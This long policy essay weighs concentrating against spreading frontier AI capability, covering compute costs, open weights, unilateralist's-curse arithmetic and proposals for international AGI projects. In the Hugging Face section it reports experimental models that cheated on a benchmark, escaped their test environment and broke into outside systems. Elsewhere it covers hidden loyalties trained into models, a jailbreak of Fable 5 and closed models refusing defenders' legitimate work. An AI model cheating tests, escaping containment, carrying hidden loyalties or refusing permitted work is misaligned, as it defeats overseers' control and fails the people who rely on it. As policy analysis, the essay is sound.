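# Policy tools for keeping frontier AI capability decentralized without raising catastrophic risk

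## What frontier AI capability is, who has it, and four ways to spread it

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. They sell access through apps and programming interfaces and usually keep the models themselves private. Some people want the capability spread much more widely, because they dislike depending on so few suppliers and distrust the power that dependence gives those suppliers. Others think that each new holder of a very capable model makes a catastrophe more likely. Governments have several tools for spreading capability, and the question is whether any of them can do so without raising that risk.

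A student with a chatbot account, a company with a copy of a model on its own servers, and a laboratory that can train a new model all have frontier AI in some sense. A policy can affect one of them without affecting the others, so it matters which kind of capability is spreading.

### What a model is and what it costs

Current frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights, and training sets them. During training, the network predicts something, such as the next word of a sentence. An algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction better. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run or retrain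 the model.

The first and largest round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Running the finished model also takes chips, because each reply requires new calculations. The term "compute" covers the chips and the software and buildings that keep them working.

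Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is low if it includes the research behind the system. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Spending has grown since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In November Anthropic told US regulators that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure,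 according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Research staff are the other large expense. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model and research staff 29–49%, with energy a much smaller share. The study is old for this field, but it helps explain why having many chips is not enough to create a frontier laboratory.

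Companies behind the frontier spend much less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu examined. Such companies can learn from others which ideas work and skip the failed experiments, though Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show how much this saves. One shortcut is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread a model's abilities even if nobody outside its developer has ever had the weights.

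### Four kinds of concentration

Four things can be concentrated, and different actors hold them: the ability to train frontier models, the models' weights, the ability to use the models, and the power to decide who else may use them.

The ability to train frontier models is the scarcest kind of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips five of the largest developers use, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

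| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, largely from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so their ability to train models depends on cloud providers, some of which are also competitors. Epoch AI calculates that those four companies and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner.

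Yet the five leading laboratories in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10–15%, according to rougher estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Others could in principle train models on the remaining chips, but that remaining share may shrink. OpenAI's compute was quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. If the two leading companies together started from a 20% share and kept up that pace, they would be using about 80% within five years.

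Who can hold a model's weights depends on what its developer chooses to publish. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host's. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, on the index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone can therefore hold the weights of a model slightly behind the frontier, though very few organisations hold those of a frontier model. Some developers release both kinds of model. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model that runs on two high-end desktop computers, as Patience (2026) noted in *Patience on AI*.

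The ability to use frontier models has spread furthest. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. But use is uneven. Bengio and colleagues thought it likely that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, under 10% of the population used AI.

A few suppliers take most of the money businesses spend on AI, but the figures need care because nearly all of them come from firms with something to gain. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs, the interfaces by which one program calls another. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, and credits the figure to Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' newest report, *2026* (2026), gives the previous year's shares as 40% for Anthropic, 27%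 for OpenAI and 21% for Google. These add up to 88%, but they are shares of spending rather than use. By September 2026 the three had 55%, 31% and 9%, or 95% between them.

Open-weight models have a larger share of use than of spending because they are cheap. In 2026 they received 4% of spending but handled 19% of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a report on the Menlo survey in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Chinese developers received 89% of what US companies spent on open models. The survey covered fewer than 400 business decision-makers, and its ranking of suppliers is less reliable than its overall findings. An earlier survey by a16z, another venture firm with investments in AI, found that OpenAI had about 56% of companies'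 spending.

The developer of a closed model also decides who else may use it, sets their prices and blocks requests it considers dangerous. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, observed that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, largely by privately weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms.

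Kostanyan gives an example of this power blocking legitimate work. In July 2026, engineers at Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, were trying to reconstruct an attack on their systems, but the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because it looked like hacking. The engineers turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The story suits Reflection's business interests, but it shows that an account with a frontier developer doesn't guarantee that its models will be usable when needed.

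Developers have options between fully open and fully closed release. In a staged release, the developer gives access first to vetted users and later to everyone. In structured access, people use the model through a service that can identify, monitor and refuse users. Both let more people use the model while the developer keeps the weights and final control.

### Four tools for spreading capability

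Publishing a model's weights is the most direct tool. Anyone with an internet connection can then get a copy, and anyone who also owns or rents the necessary chips can run it. The developer can no longer decide who else uses the model. A hosting company can still refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another host or run the model on their own hardware. Publication gives other developers a strong base to adapt, but not the ability to train a frontier model from scratch. A government can encourage publication with funding or purchasing rules, or by choosing not to restrict it.

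Public computing programs spread access to computing power, one of the inputs to AI. A government buys or rents chips and gives time on them to universities, small companies and others who could not afford it. In principle this spreads the ability to train models, but even the fifth-ranked developer in the table above had the equivalent of some 600,000 H100s. Smaller allocations still spread use, because they let people run, study and modify open-weight models. These programs don't change who holds the weights of closed models, and they give the agency that allocates the time a modest power to decide who gets it.

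An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to let rivals' products connect to a firm's system on stated terms. Telephone regulators imposed such duties, along with a stronger one called unbundling, which requires a firm to rent parts of its network to competitors separately. An AI mandate might require a developer to serve an outside company's app on the same terms as its own. This would spread use of the model and move part of the power to decide from the developer to a regulator or court. It would not spread the weights, or the ability to train, unless competitors could use their guaranteed access to distil the model.

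The last tool is the public model, which public or non-profit bodies fund, govern and offer for general use. It adds one more organisation able to train models, and it lets a body outside the industry decide who may use the model and how. Whether it spreads possession depends on whether that body publishes the weights. A public model far behind the frontier gives more people access to AI, but it doesn't spread frontier capability.

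### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of critical systems, lasting seizure of power or loss of human control over AI. The term excludes smaller harms such as ordinary fraud and unreliable answers. Decisions about whether to release a particular model depend on marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that already posed by existing models and tools.

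Biological misuse is the risk that has most visibly changed developers' behaviour. AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

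There is firmer evidence that cyber misuse occurs. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Finding vulnerabilities also helps the people who repair software, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

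Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this. They also found that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation, and that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This makes dangerous abilities easier to miss before release.

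Open weights affect all three of these routes. Developers cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors their use on private machines.

Seizure of power is different, because concentration makes it easier. Taking over a state, or ruling one without consent, has always required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom might refuse. A small group that alone controlled AI able to do their work would need far fewer of them. The group might be a government, a faction within one or the leadership of an AI company. Restricting frontier models to very few actors to prevent the misuse of weapons could therefore make a seizure of power easier, so no single measure of "spread" will track catastrophic risk as a whole.

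### The events of 2026

The dispute is older than 2026, but much of its present urgency dates from that year.

- April: Anthropic gave access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users only.
- June: the US government issued an export-control order on frontier AI.
- July: experimental OpenAI models with hacking abilities got out of their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was the attack that the company's engineers were trying to reconstruct.
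- 24 July: Microsoft led an open letter in defence of open-weight models, which 235 companies and organisations signed, Nvidia and Amazon among them. OpenAI joined later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to head off US restrictions.
- 27 July: Anthropic, which had not signed, replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyber and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.
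- 28 July: employees of frontier AI companies, 1,324 of them by Willison's count in early August, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.
- 20 November: the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of telecom equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, and found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Their recommendations begin with building one.

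## The case for concentrating frontier development in few hands

The two House chairmen want an American open-weight model to compete with the Chinese ones. Others think that nobody should publish the weights of a model above a certain level of ability, whatever country it comes from, and that very few organisations should have such models at all. They argue that some capabilities would let a small group do harm on a massive scale, and that developers can't recall published weights. If several developers hold a dangerous model, the least careful of them sets the level of safety for everyone, because one release is enough. They conclude that the number of holders must stay small.

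### A vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could have banned the research, but someone would eventually have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and some people would have used it out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual",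 and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is more than about 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

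The general remedies are drastic. One is policing that can catch almost anyone preparing an attack, which might require constant surveillance of everybody. The other is global governance strong enough to restrain states. Bostrom also suggests a milder measure for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and synthesis machines would not be sold to just anyone. The same logic supports letting people use a frontier model only through its developer's service.

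In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to AI. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin in 1995, despite having little expertise. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with an AI system to guide it through designing a pathogen and finding materials. They also think that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology and critical infrastructure, a claim that many supporters of open weights dispute.

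Concentration helps only with dangers that come from wide possession, and Bostrom's scheme includes others. A technology might give a few powerful states a strong reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons could have done if submarines had been easy to track. It might also have a hidden flaw that careful, well-coordinated people all miss.

The second step of the argument, that release is permanent, is the least controversial. It applies even to abilities the developer did not find in testing, because new techniques can draw them out later.

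But because released weights stay available, a new open model may add little to what people can already use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Restricting one more model at that level would have achieved little, so the case for concentration has to be about abilities that no open model has yet.

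### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the third step mathematically. In the model, each member of a group wants what is best for everyone, can alone take an action that affects them all, and estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action will happen if the most optimistic member overestimates its value badly enough, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought they "could do little harm" when he imported a dozen or two in 1859.

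Suppose that several developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe and publishing the weights. If *N* developers judge independently, they all get it right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that at least one releases the model is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 4%, one developer creates a 4% risk. Five create a risk of 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%, and twenty create a risk of about 56%, even though each developer is just as careful. To keep the total for twenty at 4%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.2%.

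These figures are for one decision, and developers will face many. Over ten such decisions, even a single developer has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong release. With five developers, the chance that at least one of them makes a wrong release is 87%.

Real developers also differ in how careful they are. If four of them each have a 1% chance of error and a fifth has a 30% chance, the total risk is 33%, nearly all of it from the fifth. Shutting down two of the careful ones would lower it only to 31%. A policy that reduces the number of developers without regard to which ones remain could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

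The assumption that developers judge independently is also doubtful. They run similar tests, read the same research and hire from one another, so a danger that one misses may well escape the rest. When errors are shared, adding developers raises the risk by less. In the middle column below, half of each developer's 4% chance of error comes from a single flaw that they all share.

| Developers | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
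|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 56% | 35% | 4% |

Twenty developers would be no more likely than one to release a dangerous model if they all made the same mistakes. The number of developers also doesn't matter if the danger is obvious. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that the risk stays at zero for a group of any size if the action is so bad that no one could mistake it for good.

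It is hard to measure how similar developers' release decisions are, but there is evidence that AI models, which developers may use to help assess danger, make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Neither study tested judgements about whether to release a model, but if developers come to rely on AI for those judgements, their mistakes will probably become more alike.

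Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent become less willing to act alone, not that there be fewer agents. Agents could pool evidence, set a higher bar for action or defer to the group. If five developers voted on each release and all obeyed the result, at least three would have to err together for the vote to fail. If each had an independent 4% chance of error, that would happen about 0.06% of the time, compared with 4% for a developer deciding alone. If half of the errors were shared, the vote would fail about 2% of the time, which is still safer than a sole developer.

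The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make decisions jointly and bind every developer to them, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer one developer to five. The difficulty is binding a company in another country that thinks the others are wrong. Under this model, the best reason to keep the number of developers small is that five are easier to bind than fifty.

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Armstrong says the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three.

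The theory has less support from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that more conformity would have improved the past, since mavericks and whistleblowers began much of what people now call progress. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone benefited them. Neither reply settles how much deference AI developers need now.

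### Proposals for keeping the number small

People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about who the few should be.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small rogue states, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material. Chip sellers would need licences and would have to know where each chip went. Inspectors would check the records, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country. Companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could also keep out the best state spies, partly because American companies depend on Chinese researchers. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist,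 though scientists who had verified their identity could use such a model through a service.

The ban on release matters more than the chip controls for some threats, because someone who has downloaded a model and wants only instructions for a weapon needs little computing power.

This plan would leave several companies and at least two superpowers with frontier models. Governments would test the companies' safeguards, and a company would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm. States would restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its AI, could expect rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject a single American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly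 better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait quietly for the result.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected a government-led project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies will form a coalition. He argues that a start-up can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that so important a project needs a "sane chain of command" rather than "random CEOs". The US government would control the project, constrained mainly by the checks it already faces. According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the merger, the spending and the coalition had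 not happened by 21 May 2026, though some of the deadlines had yet to pass.

The most restrictive proposals give one multinational body exclusive rights to frontier development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single secure facility, the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Members would monitor chips to enforce the rule everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed-off sites, isolated networks and security clearances. It says the consortium would share the benefits of safe AI worldwide and give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That oversight would still need voting rules and a way to enforce them.

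*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, gives much more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train large models outside it, and would have to show that those models could not meaningfully automate AI research.

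The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country held a complete copy. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If any one of them could use a switch alone, the most pessimistic of the nine governments could stop the project, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The rules would also forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one person or country.

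### Whether the few can be trusted

The argument for concentration starts from the fact that a large population includes some malicious people and some who make terrible mistakes. But the few who controlled frontier AI would come from the same population, as would the officials who chose and supervised them. If they acted maliciously or made a terrible mistake, there might be nobody left with the power to stop them.

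Several people who developed the argument raise this objection themselves. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", which a pernicious ideology or special interest could capture permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could build an unshakable totalitarian regime. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues note that a norm of conformity helps already powerful groups act together, as in a cartel of mafia bosses that survives only because none of them breaks ranks. Formal models can omit the problem entirely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding weights, lists surveillance, censorship, sudden withdrawal of service and political capture among the risks from providers that it leaves out.

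A large enough risk that a sole developer would seize power can reverse the conclusion that fewer developers are safer. Suppose a seizure of power would be as bad as a wrongful release, and only a sole developer could attempt a seizure. If developers' errors were independent, replacing twenty developers with one would reduce the total risk unless the sole developer had more than a 54% chance of seizing power. Replacing five with one would stop being worthwhile at 15%, or at 8% if the developers shared half their errors. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the case for reducing many developers to a few is much stronger than the case for going from a few to one.

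Those who favour concentration reply that power over AI is already in few hands, and that a government or coalition would answer to more people than a chief executive does. They also argue that some dangers would justify the loss of freedom. Bostrom thinks that even people deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Hendrycks and colleagues regard nonproliferation as a temporary measure to gain time for building defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment.

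Forethought's answer is the most specific. Countries in a coalition would fear one another and so insist on checks. Since few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, the median leader in a group of them is also much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. The majority vote among developers relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because leaders who face the same crisis or depend on the same ally may all give in at the same time. A coalition also doesn't protect anyone from an American government that ignores the treaty. Half the computing power would be on American soil, and the company building the AI would probably be American.

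These replies weaken the objection, but they describe institutions that do not exist yet. Forethought's proposal tentatively considers an international project desirable and feasible. Its author still holds that view but has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because AI progress may not accelerate as suddenly as the author once expected. Ordinary commercial incentives may also be enough to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, which would reduce the need to risk a monopoly.

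## The case for spreading frontier capability widely

People who want few developers treat abuse of power by those few as a danger that good institutions could contain. Their opponents consider such abuse the greater danger. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in August 2026 that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

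The case for spreading frontier capability widely rests on several independent arguments. Concentrated AI could let a few people seize power or hold it permanently. A closed provider is a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it. Customers and countries that rent AI can lose access overnight. The more people can examine a model, the more of its faults they will find. These arguments call for different degrees of decentralization. A hospital worried about losing service needs one decent model on its own machines, whereas stopping a would-be dictator may take rivals with comparable AI.

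### Full access and rented access

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of this case in opposing proposals to license frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model, or a pen or a computer, incapable of harm. A regulator who wants to be certain of preventing harm must therefore deny people the model itself and allow them only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But the company's staff still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows.

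If only a few people have access to frontier AI, ambitious people will try to join them. Some will steal the weights or bribe someone who has them. Others will seek senior jobs at the AI company, or in the government department that supervises it. Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He would rather regulate uses, for example by requiring disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

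Howard also thought that restrictions would fail. Training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2023, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, and he expected volunteers to pool their gaming computers as well. This argument is weaker now that estimates of training costs are much higher. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. He also says that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. Higher costs make control more practical than Howard believed, but they also make the gap between owners and renters harder to close.

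### Coups without accomplices

Howard warned that those with full access could become more powerful than any state, but did not explain how they would take over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*: AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal can otherwise stop a takeover. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

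Suppose a plot needs *N* people, and each has an independent probability *q* of refusing or informing on the others. The plot survives with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is 5%, a plot that needs fifty people has about an 8% chance of survival, and one that needs five has a 77% chance. The unilateralist's curse relies on the same formula, but here needing more people makes harm less likely. Real soldiers watch one another and tend to refuse or obey together, so the protection is weaker than the formula implies. With AI the protection could disappear, because a thousand copies of one model will probably all make the same choice. If the model obeys its controller, adding copies adds no chance of refusal.

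Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that openly answer to one person. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain enough power to seize the rest. The last two don't require existing command of an army, so the argument applies to company executives as well as presidents.

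Their remedies are more moderate than universal open weights. They want developers to forbid and prevent the use of AI for coups, look for hidden loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one developer. Publishing weights could backfire, because plotters with enough chips could retrain a published model until it stopped refusing to help them. It also wouldn't help against a model that a company never releases. The threat of a coup is a strong reason to have several holders of frontier AI who can check one another, but a much weaker reason to let everyone have it.

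### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, customers of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, learned how quickly they could lose access to a model. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. When a request touched on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model answered instead. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when it made this switch for distillation requests. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Konwinski was less concerned about the bad decision than about the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

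At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a government export-control order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. After seeing a demonstration, Anthropic objected that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

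Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had gone 19 days without the models. The report that set off the order came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for American organisations. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

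A foreign customer of Anthropic therefore depends on both the company and the US government, and in June the government gave no notice. Kahn reports that the British government has since begun to study how losing American frontier models would affect the country. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI instead. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. According to the commentary *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Anthropic had also made a smaller sudden change by beginning to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, and such changes made developers wary of building on any single closed provider.

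Open weights protect against this kind of loss because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. They would have helped little in June, when Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed online. Open models were several months behind the frontier, so a downloaded one would probably have been no better than those. Open weights would matter far more if Washington cut a country off from every American model at once, because subscriptions to three American companies would not help then.

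### The breach at Hugging Face

A month later, both sides of the dispute claimed a second example as support. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a closed-off environment. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* describes how the models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, escaped, exploited a software flaw unknown to its makers and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while the company tightened its test environments and its monitoring of its models' reasoning.

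Supporters of open weights pointed out that these were closed models controlled by one of the world's most experienced developers. They also stressed that the closed models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate. Nvidia argued that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines lose time when they most need it. It was launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that campaigns for open models as defensive tools.

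On the other side, Yoav Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to. Artzi, an academic whose own research relies on open models, compares a closed model to a pistol in a locked cabinet and an open one to a pistol left on the table. Amodei had long argued that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release, and Axios called the breach a live test of that argument.

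The breach was a poor test of rules about publishing weights, since the models escaped before release and no such rule would have prevented it. Keeping the weights private did help afterwards, because OpenAI could stop its own experiments. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model with the same abilities, Hugging Face might have had nobody to contact. Providers could verify their customers to avoid turning investigators away, but a company under attack would still have to wait for approval.

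The breach is also relevant to the claim that wide access helps people find faults, since outsiders had no chance to examine those models first. Konwinski describes safety as "error correction" and credits the progress of medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) suggests that auditors might check whether an open model plants backdoors in code or suppresses certain answers before relying on it. Similar audits might expose some of the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear.

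Supporters often cite open-source software, whose users have found and repaired faults for decades. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, so outsiders mostly have to test how the model behaves. Some of that testing works without the weights. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5, a closed model. When someone finds a fault in an open model, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

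### The open-weights letter

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the launch prompted the industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared on 24 July.

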